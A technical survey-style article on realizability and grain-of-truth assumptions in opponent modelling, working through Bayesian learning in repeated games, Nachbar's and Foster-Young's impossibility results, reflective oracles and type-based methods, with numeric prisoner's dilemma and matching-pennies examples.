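# Implicit realizability assumptions in opponent modelling, opponent shaping and language-model agents

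## What a learner must assume about the other players

Opponent modelling is the study of agents that predict other agents and act on the predictions. For example, a poker program might estimate how often its opponent bluffs, and a language model negotiating a price might estimate the lowest offer the seller will take. In most designs, the agent starts with a set of candidate descriptions of the other player and uses the observed moves to decide between them. This works as intended only if one of the candidates is right, a condition that designers seldom state. Statisticians call this condition realizability, and game theorists call the version for games a grain of truth. Game theorists have found their version much harder to satisfy, because the other player may be modelling the agent in the same way.

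### The game, the policy and the prior

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. In the repeated game, the players meet round after round with no fixed end, see all past moves, and discount the future, so a point earned k rounds from now counts as δ^k points today, with δ between 0 and 1.

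A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives a player's action probabilities after every possible history of play. *Always defect* is a policy. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. Ten rounds can unfold in 4^10 ways, a little over a million, and a policy specifies action probabilities after each of them, though only one occurs in actual play.

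A best response is a policy that maximises a player's expected payoff given some belief about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium. So are two grim triggers if δ is at least 1/2, because defecting against a grim trigger gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round.

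A Bayesian learner that does not know the other player's policy starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of policies it can represent, and a prior that gives each of them a positive weight. After each move, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the move, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the class contains two equally weighted policies, one that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round and one that cooperates with probability 0.1. One cooperative move raises the first policy's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, and another raises it to about 0.99. The learner forecasts the next move by averaging the two policies' forecasts under the current weights.

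### Realizability, grain of truth and absolute continuity

Realizability means that the hypothesis class contains the process generating the data. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent smaller than the world it reasons about, describes it as the assumption that the prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Among players, realizability is called a grain of truth, and it requires each player's prior to give positive probability to the policies the others actually use. When realizability fails, the learner's model is misspecified.

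Absolute continuity is weaker, requiring only that the learner's belief give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in actual play. Suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin to choose its first move and then repeats that move forever. The learner's class contains only *always cooperate* and *always defect*, each with weight one half. The opponent's policy is not in the class, so there is no grain of truth, but the learner's belief assigns the correct probability to every sequence of moves the opponent might play.

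Absolute continuity is a strict condition because it also covers events that depend on the infinite future. For example, an opponent might cooperate with probability 0.7 in each round, while the learner knows only that this probability is constant and has a uniform prior over values from 0 to 1. Every finite sequence of moves has positive probability under this prior. But the long-run share of cooperation will be 0.7 with probability 1, and the uniform prior assigns probability zero to any single value, so absolute continuity fails. The harm is slight here because the learner's forecast for the next move still converges to 0.7, although its forecast for the whole infinite future never becomes accurate.

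Usage of the term "grain of truth" varies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses it for absolute continuity together with a requirement that best responses stay inside the class, and uses "strong" grain of truth for cases where the true process has positive weight. If that weight is w, the true probability of any event is at most 1/w times the probability the learner gives it, a bound that absolute continuity alone does not guarantee.

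### What a grain of truth buys

The ceiling leads directly to the basic guarantee of Bayesian prediction. Forecasters often measure error by log loss: a learner that gave probability q to the move which then occurred loses −ln q, in units called nats. Certainty in the right move costs nothing and a forecast of one half costs 0.69. Over many rounds the losses add up to −ln ξ(x), where x is the sequence of the opponent's moves and ξ(x) is the probability that the learner's forecasts together gave to it, taking the learner's own moves as given. Write ρ(x) for the probability of the same sequence under a candidate policy ρ with prior weight w(ρ). Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, set out the derivation, which is short:

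ξ(x) = Σ w(ρ) ρ(x) ≥ w(ρ*) ρ*(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ρ*(x) + ln(1/w(ρ*))

The sum contains no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, and taking logarithms gives the bottom line. Now let ρ* be the opponent's true policy. However long the game lasts, the learner's total loss exceeds that of an observer who knew the policy from the start by at most ln(1/w). With a prior weight of w = 0.01, the excess is at most about 4.6 nats. If the opponent is deterministic, the informed observer loses nothing, so the learner can give the actual move a probability of one half or less in at most six rounds. A weight of one in a million raises the limit to 13.8 nats, or nineteen such rounds. A small positive weight therefore adds little loss, but a weight of zero gives no bound, because ln(1/w) grows without limit as w approaches zero.

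Log loss is convenient here but not essential. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extends the guarantee to other loss functions, again for a class that contains the truth. In that case, the learner's expected loss exceeds the informed observer's by an amount at most of the order of the square root of the observer's loss.

### From accurate prediction to equilibrium

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove that players who learn to predict each other's play accurately end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium. Each player knows their own payoffs, observes every move, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to those beliefs. Players don't need to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational. The central condition is that the true distribution of play is absolutely continuous with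 respect to each player's belief.

Under that condition the forecasts merge with the truth. Along almost every path of play, the largest gap between the believed and real probabilities, taken over all future events however distant, shrinks to zero. This is an older result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) restate for learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Since each player is best-responding to a belief that has become nearly correct about future play, play comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, for every ε > 0 there is almost surely a time after which play stays ε-close to the play of an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

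Few interesting classes satisfy the condition by construction, but small ones do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses policies that cooperate up to some round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. In a simpler version, the class contains only grim trigger and *always defect*, δ = 0.9, and each player gives grim trigger some prior probability p. Cooperating in the first round is better when p(4δ − 2) > (1 − p)(1 − δ), or when p is above roughly 0.059. A player above this threshold cooperates until it sees a defection, which is grim trigger. A player below it defects at once and never has a reason to stop, which is *always defect*. Both best responses are in the class, so both players' priors contain a grain of truth wherever p falls. Two players above the threshold cooperate forever. If either is below it, both defect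 from the second round at the latest. Each outcome is an equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which one occurs. A player that sets p to 5% instead of 6% can therefore receive 2 fewer points in nearly every round.

The guarantee also covers only the histories that play actually reaches. Suppose a learner assigns probability 1 to its opponent cooperating once and then defecting whatever happens, while the opponent in fact plays tit for tat. The learner's best response to its belief is to defect in every round. It then sees one cooperation followed by endless defection, exactly as it predicted, so its log loss is zero. Because it never cooperates, it gets no evidence that a single cooperative move would lose 1 point but bring the opponent back to cooperation, after which the learner could earn 3 points a round instead of 1.

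This case is consistent with the theorem. Believed play and real play coincide, so absolute continuity holds, and mutual defection is the equilibrium play of two players who always defect. But the actual policies are not an equilibrium, and the learner's hypothesis about the opponent is false. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the theorem to language-model agents that sample from their beliefs instead of best-responding to them. Kang still assumes absolute continuity explicitly, and the conclusion again holds only along the realised path.

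### Prediction without realizability, and action

The inequality behind the log-loss bound holds for any sequence of moves and any candidate in the class, so it doesn't depend on ρ* being true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that even a misspecified learner has bounded loss relative to the best of its hypotheses. They suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts, whom the learner trusts in proportion to their track record.

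How reassuring this is depends on how well the best expert predicts. Suppose the learner whose two candidates cooperate with probability 0.9 and 0.1 faces an opponent that tosses a fair coin each round. The odds in favour of the more cooperative candidate are 9 to the power of the number of cooperations minus the number of defections. At a surplus of three cooperations, the learner is 99.9% sure of the cooperative policy. At a surplus of three defections, it is just as sure of the uncooperative one, and it keeps switching between them forever. Its total loss never exceeds that of the better candidate by more than ln 2. But each candidate loses on average about 0.51 nats a round more than a plain forecast of one half, so the gap between the learner's loss and that of the true forecast grows at a steady rate. Demski and Garrabrant list endless oscillation among the things that can go wrong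 without realizability, along with poor calibration, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and mistaken causal structure.

Realizability matters more for actions than for predictions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that plans with a prior over all computable environments, has bounded predictive loss relative to any computable predictor, even if its own environment is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for its actions all require realizability. As the tit-for-tat case shows, the bound on prediction does not carry over to actions, because log loss scores only what happened, while the value of an action depends on what would have followed the alternatives. Even a grain of truth is not always sufficient. Leike and colleagues note that in an unknown environment, where one wrong move can do permanent damage, a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid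 the exploration it needs and never learn to act well.

Online-learning guarantees for a learner's actions are only an apparent exception. They mention no hypothesis class, but they bound external regret, which is the gap between the learner's payoff and what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. Keeping those moves fixed ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different actions. For example, a player who always defects against tit for tat has zero external regret, because defection was the better reply to the opponent's move in every round. Over T rounds, that player earns T + 4 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 3T. Policy regret, which accounts for the opponent's reactions, is therefore 2T − 4.

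*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proved that no algorithm that observes only its own payoffs can guarantee policy regret growing more slowly than T when the opponent may adapt in any way. If the opponent has bounded memory, an algorithm whose external regret grows like T^(1/2) can be converted into one whose policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Assuming bounded memory amounts to assuming a hypothesis class, which includes tit for tat but excludes grim trigger. Current work still needs some such condition. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes a fixed map from the learner's last m policies to the opponent's response. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), each hypothesis assigns each action a set of outcome distributions instead of a single one. The learner's model can therefore be less specific,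 but the regret guarantee still holds only if the true hypothesis is in the class.

### Stationarity and independence

Realizability is different from stationarity, the assumption that the opponent's behaviour does not change over time, though people often confuse the two. The coin-tossing opponent above is stationary but outside the learner's class. An opponent that learns can be inside the class, because a policy is a function of the whole history. For example, a player that counts the other side's past moves and best-responds to the tally seems to change from one round to the next, but it follows one fixed rule throughout. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture may include other agents' learning dynamics, and if the true dynamics have weight w, the ln(1/w) bound applies unchanged.

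A learner needs a hypothesis class that contains the right kind of change, and Genewein and colleagues showed that neural networks can acquire hypotheses about change from data. They trained networks to predict binary sequences whose statistics shifted at unannounced points. On 10,000 sequences of 256 symbols, an LSTM matched the optimal Bayesian predictor, which averages over possible patterns of shifts.

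A standard learner also assumes that its opponent's move is independent of its own. It works out its best response by holding its belief about the opponent fixed while varying its own move, an approach Meulemans and colleagues call decoupled. Even if the belief contains the opponent's exact policy, this calculation can mislead when the opponent is a copy of the learner. Two identical deterministic players facing the same history always make the same move, so they never receive the payoffs 5 and 0.

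### Where practical systems make the assumption

Most working systems never write down a prior over policies, so their assumption about the other players is implicit in another part of the design. In type-based opponent modelling, the designer supplies a list of possible opponent types, and the learner assumes it faces one of them and infers which. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent will learn. Shaping methods such as LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) assume that the other agent follows a particular learning rule. Meulemans and colleagues observe that such methods often assume the other agent is not itself watching how its co-players learn.

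For a network trained against a pool of co-players, the realizability assumption is that the pool includes the kinds of opponent it will face. Genewein and colleagues explain that training a network with memory on tasks drawn from some distribution amounts to showing it data from a Bayesian mixture, with that distribution as the prior. A kind of opponent missing from the pool has zero weight in the mixture, and how the network handles it depends on generalisation, which the bound does not cover. The last place the assumption can appear is in a belief that treats a similar agent as independent. This matters most for language-model agents, where both players may run on the same model while each plans as if the other's choice were unrelated to its own.

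## Why a class of opponents that includes equals is hard to build

A grain of truth is hard to arrange when the other players are learners of the same kind, because each learner's class of opponent policies must then include best responses to priors over that same class. The best response to such a prior is often outside the class, because it has to tell the candidates apart and treat each one differently. In that case, an opponent built the same way also plays a policy outside the class, and the learner has given zero weight to an opponent just like itself.

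The first and last steps follow from the design. Whether the best response leaves the class depends on the class and the game, and most of the theory is about when it does.

### One turn of the circle

Suppose a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and has a class of three opponent policies: *tit for tat* with prior weight 1/2, and *always cooperate* and *always defect* with 1/4 each. Against tit for tat, the learner does best by cooperating forever, which is worth 30 points in total. Against the other two, it does best by defecting forever, which is worth 50 points against *always cooperate* and 10 against *always defect*. But *always cooperate* and tit for tat behave identically until the learner defects, so the learner has to defect at least once to tell them apart.

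The best response, *probe* for short, opens with a defection. If the opponent also defected in round one, it must be *always defect*, and probe defects forever. Otherwise, probe cooperates in round two and sees how the opponent responds to the opening defection. If the opponent cooperates again, it is *always cooperate*, and probe defects from round three on. If it defects, it is *tit for tat*, and probe cooperates from then on. Probe earns 29.2 points in expectation, compared with 24.75 for tit for tat, the best policy inside the class.

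If the opponent is a second learner with the same class and prior, it also plays probe. Both players defect in round one, each concludes that the other always defects, and both defect in every later round. Each predicts the other's later moves correctly despite being wrong about its policy. Each collects 10 points, whereas two tit-for-tat players would collect 30 each.

If the priors differ, the forecasts themselves can become undefined. Suppose one player assigns prior probabilities of 94% to tit for tat, 5% to *always defect* and 1% to *always cooperate*. Testing the opponent no longer raises its expected payoff, so this player opens with cooperation and defects forever if the opponent's first move is a defection. When probe defects in round one, the player becomes certain that it faces *always defect*. Probe then cooperates in round two, but no policy in the player's class defects first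 and cooperates second. All three weights are now zero, so Bayes' rule cannot normalise them into a posterior.

Adding probe to the class does not solve the problem. Probe cooperates forever with anyone who cooperates once and then defects once, because it identifies that player as tit for tat. A learner can exploit this by cooperating in round one and defecting from then on, which earns 45 points. If the learner's prior on probe exceeds about 2%, its best response opens with cooperation and is a new policy outside the enlarged class. Leike and colleagues point out the same effect in the cooperate-until-some-round class described earlier, which loses its grain of truth when tit for tat is added. They regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

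### Nachbar's evil twins

One example does not rule out a cleverer class that would work. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) proved that in many repeated games, players who best-respond to sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a policy that the other was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2005) turns this into a conflict between three properties of the hypothesis classes.

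- **Learnability:** if both players use policies from the classes, each player's forecasts of the next move become accurate along the path of play. Any countable class can have this property, because a prior can give every member some weight.
- **Consistency:** each player has an approximate best response inside the class that the other player considers. "Best response" here means a policy that stays nearly optimal after every history the player thinks possible.
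- **Diversity:** if a policy is in the class, so are certain trivial variants of it. These include the same policy with its actions relabelled, available to either player, and, for a policy that randomises, some deterministic policy that picks only moves the original makes with non-negligible probability.

Any complexity limit that applies equally to both players produces a diverse class, such as all policies that depend only on the last k rounds or all policies that a computer program can carry out.

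The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the faces agree, and the other player wins it if they differ. Suppose the matcher uses a deterministic policy from the class. By diversity, the other player's class contains the same policy with heads and tails swapped, which Nachbar calls the evil twin. Both players see the same history, so the twin always shows the opposite face and the matcher loses every round. By learnability, the matcher comes to forecast the twin's moves accurately. A player with accurate forecasts could win every round, so the matcher's policy cannot be a best response. The same argument rules out every deterministic policy in the class as a best response. Randomising does not avoid the problem, because a player that randomises between moves must expect them to be about equally good. A deterministic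 variant of its policy is then nearly optimal too, and that variant also has an evil twin.

The theorem has two versions. In the first, the conflict arises for sufficiently impatient players if neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. The second covers players of any patience but requires a condition called MM. Under MM, the highest payoff each player can guarantee with a fixed action is strictly lower than that player's minmax payoff, which is what the player gets by responding optimally when the opponent chooses its probabilities to keep that payoff as low as possible. In matching pennies, the two payoffs are 0 and 1/2.

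The conflict remains when play is only approximately optimal, provided the approximation is close enough. It doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant and guarantees 1 point, the minmax payoff. The class with probe failed in this game because of its particular members, and the grim-trigger class has a grain of truth.

Nachbar's theorem also allows for learning players to reach equilibrium. The survey article *Belief Learning* stresses this with the example of fictitious play, in which each player forecasts from the frequencies of the other's past moves, as if the other drew every move from one fixed distribution. These beliefs are inconsistent because both players actually respond to the frequencies they track, yet variants of fictitious play converge in many games. The theorem rules out a broad, even-handed class that also contains the players' best responses.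 A learnable and consistent class in these games must leave out some policies that diversity would require, which builds part of an equilibrium into the beliefs before play begins.

### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (1999; final version 2001) reach a negative result without any condition on the hypothesis class. They assume instead that players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Their game is matching pennies with each player's payoffs shifted by small amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. Each player knows its own shifts but not the other's.

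For example, the matcher might get an extra 0.002 points whenever it shows heads. If it expects the opponent to show heads with probability q, heads is worth q + 0.002 and tails is worth 1 − q. The matcher is indifferent only at q = 0.499, and at any other forecast it shows one face for certain. When the payoff shifts are drawn from a continuous distribution, exact indifference has probability zero, so perfectly rational players do not randomise. But if the opponent could predict the matcher's certain move, it would win the round, and the matcher would have a reason to change that move. So in almost every round, at least one player gives a non-negligible probability to a move that the other is certain not to make. Foster and Young show that this happens whatever learning rule the players use.

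The result assumes exact optimisation and a game whose only equilibrium requires randomising, so it doesn't rule out convergence for players who optimise approximately. It also requires the continuous distribution. *Belief Learning* explains that if the actual pair of payoff functions has positive prior probability, players who learn to predict the path of play do converge to equilibrium play. Even with continuous shifts, play can still converge in a weaker sense. Each player's moves are deterministic given its private payoffs, but they can look random, in equilibrium proportions, to someone who doesn't know those payoffs.

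### Learning only what optimal players do

Learnability in Nachbar's sense covers every path of play that two members of the class could produce, including paths that no sensible opponent would follow. In a coordination game where both players get 1 point if they show the same face and nothing otherwise, the evil twin of *always heads* is *always tails*. When these two strategies meet, both players score zero in every round, although the opponent playing *always tails* could earn a point a round by switching to heads.

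Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore requires players to predict only the path that their own approximately optimal policies generate. Norman proves that if the class contains those policies and the players learn that path, play eventually approximates an ε-equilibrium. Like the Kalai and Lehrer theorem, this is an on-path result, covering only the histories that play reaches.

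The weaker requirement makes some diverse classes workable. In coordination games, Norman gives both players a uniform prior over all policies with memory up to some sufficiently large bound. This class fails Nachbar's test, because some of its members miscoordinate forever and a best response to them would leave the class. But it also contains approximately optimal policies that eventually coordinate, and the players learn to predict the resulting play. The players must know the memory bound. Without one, policies that have looked alike so far could still differ without limit in the future.

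Norman shows that Nachbar's impossibility result still holds under the weaker requirement, but for a smaller set of games that satisfy a condition called MM*. Suppose a player fixes an action and the opponent plays a best response to it, choosing the one worst for the player if there are several. MM* holds if, for each player, even the best action to fix earns strictly less than the player's minmax payoff. The only difference from MM is that the opponent may no longer hurt itself to hurt the player.

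| Game | Best fixed action, any reply allowed | Best fixed action, opponent replies in its own interest | Minmax payoff | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Coordination | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | MM |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | MM and MM* |

Rock-paper-scissors also satisfies MM*. In games that satisfy this condition, if the players are impatient enough, a diverse class that contains their approximate best responses cannot support even on-path learning. For more patient players, Norman proves the same impossibility only when every approximately optimal pair of policies gives every action positive probability after every history. Nachbar's original theorem then applies, because optimal play can reach every path, including the evil twin's. The remaining difficulty is therefore mainly in games where players must stay unpredictable, which is also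 where Foster and Young found it.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Another approach is to build a class rich enough to contain the best responses to itself. The class of all computable policies is not rich enough, because a best response to a prior over all of them is generally not computable. Simulation doesn't help either, because if each player's program runs the other's to predict its action, the simulations nest forever and neither program finishes.

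A reflective oracle breaks this regress. In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a threshold p. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random. The program in the query may itself have access to the oracle.

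The oracle avoids a paradox because it can answer randomly when a probability is exactly at the threshold. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where a random answer is allowed. This resembles the equilibrium of matching pennies, where each player can avoid being exploited only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

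Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and take as their class every policy that a randomising program can compute with access to it. Some programs never halt on some inputs, which leaves part of the probability unassigned, so the oracle allocates the missing probability to the possible outputs. Since one can list all the programs in order, a prior can give each resulting policy a positive weight. The learner's overall forecast is a weighted average over this list, and a program with the oracle can compute that too.

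The last step is to show that the best response is in the class. A program with the oracle can estimate the expected value V of each action to any precision, but it cannot always choose the better one, because no finite precision can prove that two values are exactly equal. The construction uses a second program that outputs 1 with probability (V(C) − V(D) + 1)/2, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and C and D are the two actions. The policy asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, then plays C if the answer is yes and D if it is no. If the values tie, the oracle may answer randomly, but both actions are then optimal. This procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the best response belongs to the class and has positive weight in every player's prior.

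This does not contradict the impossibility theorems. Wyeth and colleagues identify which condition fails in each case. The class is learnable, consistent and closed under relabelling, but it lacks the deterministic variants that Nachbar's diversity condition requires. For example, a policy can query the oracle in round t for the move that the t-th program on the list is more likely to make, and then make the other one. Every deterministic program on the list makes a different move from this policy in its own round, so none can stay within the policy's possible moves forever. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class is countable and cannot accommodate payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' forecasts enough to make the two actions in matching pennies exactly equal in value.

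### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

A grain of truth is still not enough when players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing its rules. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other player always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three, although it could win every round by always showing heads. Each agent's prior assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from its routine, so neither agent tries anything else or collects the evidence that would correct its prior.

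Thompson sampling adds the missing exploration. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes tests hypotheses that conflict with the one it considers most likely. If all agents use Thompson sampling over the oracle-based class, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response converges to 1 in any computable multi-agent environment. The agents still may not learn what would happen after histories they never visit.

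For known repeated games, Wyeth and colleagues supply a proof missing from the 2016 paper. They construct a forecast inside the class that gives every member at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, and show that ordinary Bayesian players who use it satisfy the conditions of the Kalai and Lehrer theorem. The players don't need to explore artificially or know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, very impatient players of this kind end up choosing each action with almost equal probability, although they aren't designed to randomise. The extended construction also handles more than two actions and players with different sets of actions.

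### The price of the oracle

The resulting policies are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. An agent that has to move by a deadline can use the current guess, without knowing how far off it is.

The more serious problem is that all players must share the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can resolve the same mutual predictions differently. In the coordination game, two players who reason about each other might both show heads under one oracle and both show tails under another. A shared oracle settles in advance which outcome they expect, but players with different oracles might expect different outcomes. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the shared oracle as a general assumption, though they suggest it might suit members of a common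 culture or the parts of a single mind. The construction proves that a large class can contain its own best responses, but it doesn't explain how independently built agents would come to share an oracle.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

An agent that cannot simulate an equal opponent may still notice regularities in the opponent's behaviour. This suggests replacing complete opponent models with incomplete ones that only constrain what the opponent may do. In two rounds of matching pennies, for example, a hypothesis could be that the opponent will switch faces in the second round, without assigning a probability to which face it shows first. Formally, the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, as in the work on robust bandits. A true constraint can be far simpler than the opponent it describes, so a small agent can hold a correct hypothesis about a more complicated opponent.

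Without a single distribution, the agent cannot maximise its expected payoff, but it can use minimax regret. For each policy, it finds the largest gap, across all distributions that the constraint allows, between the policy's payoff and what an agent that knew the distribution would have earned. It then chooses the policy with the smallest such gap. With the constraint above, the matcher should toss a coin in round one and show the opposite of the opponent's first face in round two. Its regret is then at most half a point, while a fixed opening face risks a full point. Maximising the worst-case payoff would often be too pessimistic to support learning. With a slot machine of unknown quality, the worst case is that the next play pays nothing, however well the machine has paid so far.

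Vanessa Kosoy developed this approach, and *Infra Bayesian Haggling* describes a later algorithm from the same research programme, for repeated games, that arguably leads to outcomes no player could improve on without making another worse off. Kosoy's approach doesn't make precise forecasts, so it can't exploit regularities that the constraints leave out. Reapplying minimax regret after an observation can lead to a different plan from the original, so the agent has to commit to a whole policy at the start instead of updating and replanning as a Bayesian would. The approach also still assumes realizability, since at least one constraint in the class has to be true.

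### What this means for a finite network

A neural network of fixed size, with limited memory and finite numerical precision, can compute only finitely many policies. A prior can therefore cover every policy that networks of that size can compute, which makes the class learnable. The class is also diverse in Nachbar's sense, because swapping two outputs relabels the actions, and always taking the most probable output makes a randomising network deterministic while leaving the rest of its computation essentially unchanged. So in matching pennies, and in any other game that satisfies MM, no network of that size is close enough to a best response to such a prior. The reflective-oracle construction does not avoid this problem, because it depends on a class without those deterministic variants. A larger network could model all the smaller ones and respond well to them, but two players cannot both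 use this solution against each other, because each network would have to be larger than the other.

Real networks are unlikely to have such an even-handed prior. Training leads them to assign high probability to some opponents and little or none to others, so the diversity condition may fail and the theorem may not apply. Two networks with similar training might then predict each other well, for much the same reason that players with a shared oracle do. That success would depend on what their training had in common, so it would be weak evidence of how either network would perform against an equally capable opponent trained differently.

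## Opponent models built from a list of types

Designers of practical agents usually write down a short list of policies the other player might follow, rather than attempt a prior over everything that player could do. The agent then works out during play which policy it is facing. Game theorists call each policy on the list a type, after John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on players with private information. Realizability here means that the opponent's actual policy is on the list.

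### How the method works

Ad hoc coordination is the problem of interacting with unfamiliar agents without any prior agreement. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proposed a general algorithm for it, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). In HBA, a type can be any program that computes a policy. An expert can write the types, or software can generate them from the rules of the game or records of past play.

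The learner gives each type a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each of the opponent's moves. It then picks the action a with the highest expected payoff E. Leaving out changes in the state of the game, the formula is:

E(a | H) = Σ_θ w(θ | H) Σ_b θ(b | H) [u(a, b) + δ max_a′ E(a′ | H, a, b)]

Here H is the history, w(θ | H) is the current weight of type θ, θ(b | H) is the probability that this type makes move b, and u(a, b) is the learner's immediate payoff. The last term is the discounted value of the best continuation, so the learner must search a tree of possible futures. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so implementations look only a few moves ahead or sample some of the branches.

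*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a version in which the learner also updates the weights along each imagined future. The learner can therefore value a move for what it would reveal. Given the earlier list of *tit for tat*, *always cooperate* and *always defect*, the full calculation produces *probe*, a strategy of defecting once to see how the opponent reacts.

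If the true type is on the list with positive weight and the opponent keeps to it, Kalai and Lehrer's result applies, so the learner's predictions become accurate. The prior can still affect payoffs. In Albrecht and colleagues' experiments, HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, yet different priors led to different long-run payoffs because they produced different opening moves, and the opponents reacted to those moves.

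### When the true type is missing

Suppose the learner is the matcher in matching pennies, now scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponent shows heads with probability 0.6 in every round. The learner's list has only two types, one that shows heads with probability 0.3 and one that shows heads with probability 0.9, and each starts with a weight of one half.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.3 type by 1/3, and each tail multiplies them by 7. After 100 rounds with 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. The learner therefore shows tails and expects to earn 0.4 points a round, but it loses 60% of the rounds and averages −0.2. Showing heads would earn +0.2, and tossing a coin, which requires no model, would earn 0.

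In about 24% of runs, the first 100 rounds contain 64 or more heads by chance, which is enough to make the learner show heads. After 1,000 rounds, fewer than 1% of runs still favour heads.

The posterior settles on 0.3 because that type is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss per round from forecasting with the wrong probability. If the true probability of heads is q and the type's is p, the divergence is

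D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is about 0.192 nats for the 0.3 type and 0.311 for the 0.9 type. After t rounds, the typical odds in favour of the closer type are its prior odds times e^(t × the difference between the two divergences). Here that is e^11.9, or about 150,000. The learner kept switching between types against the earlier coin-tossing opponent because that opponent was equally far from both, but if one type is even slightly closer, its weight tends to 1.

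The closest type may not be the best one to act on, because log loss and payoffs penalise different errors. The 0.9 type has a large log loss whenever tails comes up, which happens often with this opponent. But the learner's payoff depends only on whether it puts the probability of heads above or below one half, and the 0.9 type is on the correct side.

Even adding a much better type, such as a fair coin, may not help. The fair coin's divergence from this opponent is only 0.02 nats, so its weight would soon approach 1. A learner certain of a fair coin would be indifferent between heads and tails, but the other two types keep a tiny weight, nearly all of it on 0.3, which breaks the tie in favour of tails. The learner still loses 0.2 points a round, while believing that its choice hardly matters.

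### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The same rule holds when several players have wrong models of each other. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for such players. Each player has a set of models, and each model gives a probability distribution over what the player will observe after each of its own actions. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal given some belief that puts weight only on the models that diverge least from what actually happens. Nash equilibrium also requires each policy to be optimal given the player's beliefs, but those beliefs must be correct. In the pennies example, if the opponent's probability is fixed at 0.6, the learner's only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to believe it is 0.3 and always show tails.

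The divergence is an average over the player's actions, weighted by how often the player takes each one, so the best-fitting model can depend on what the player does. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. It believes sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges.

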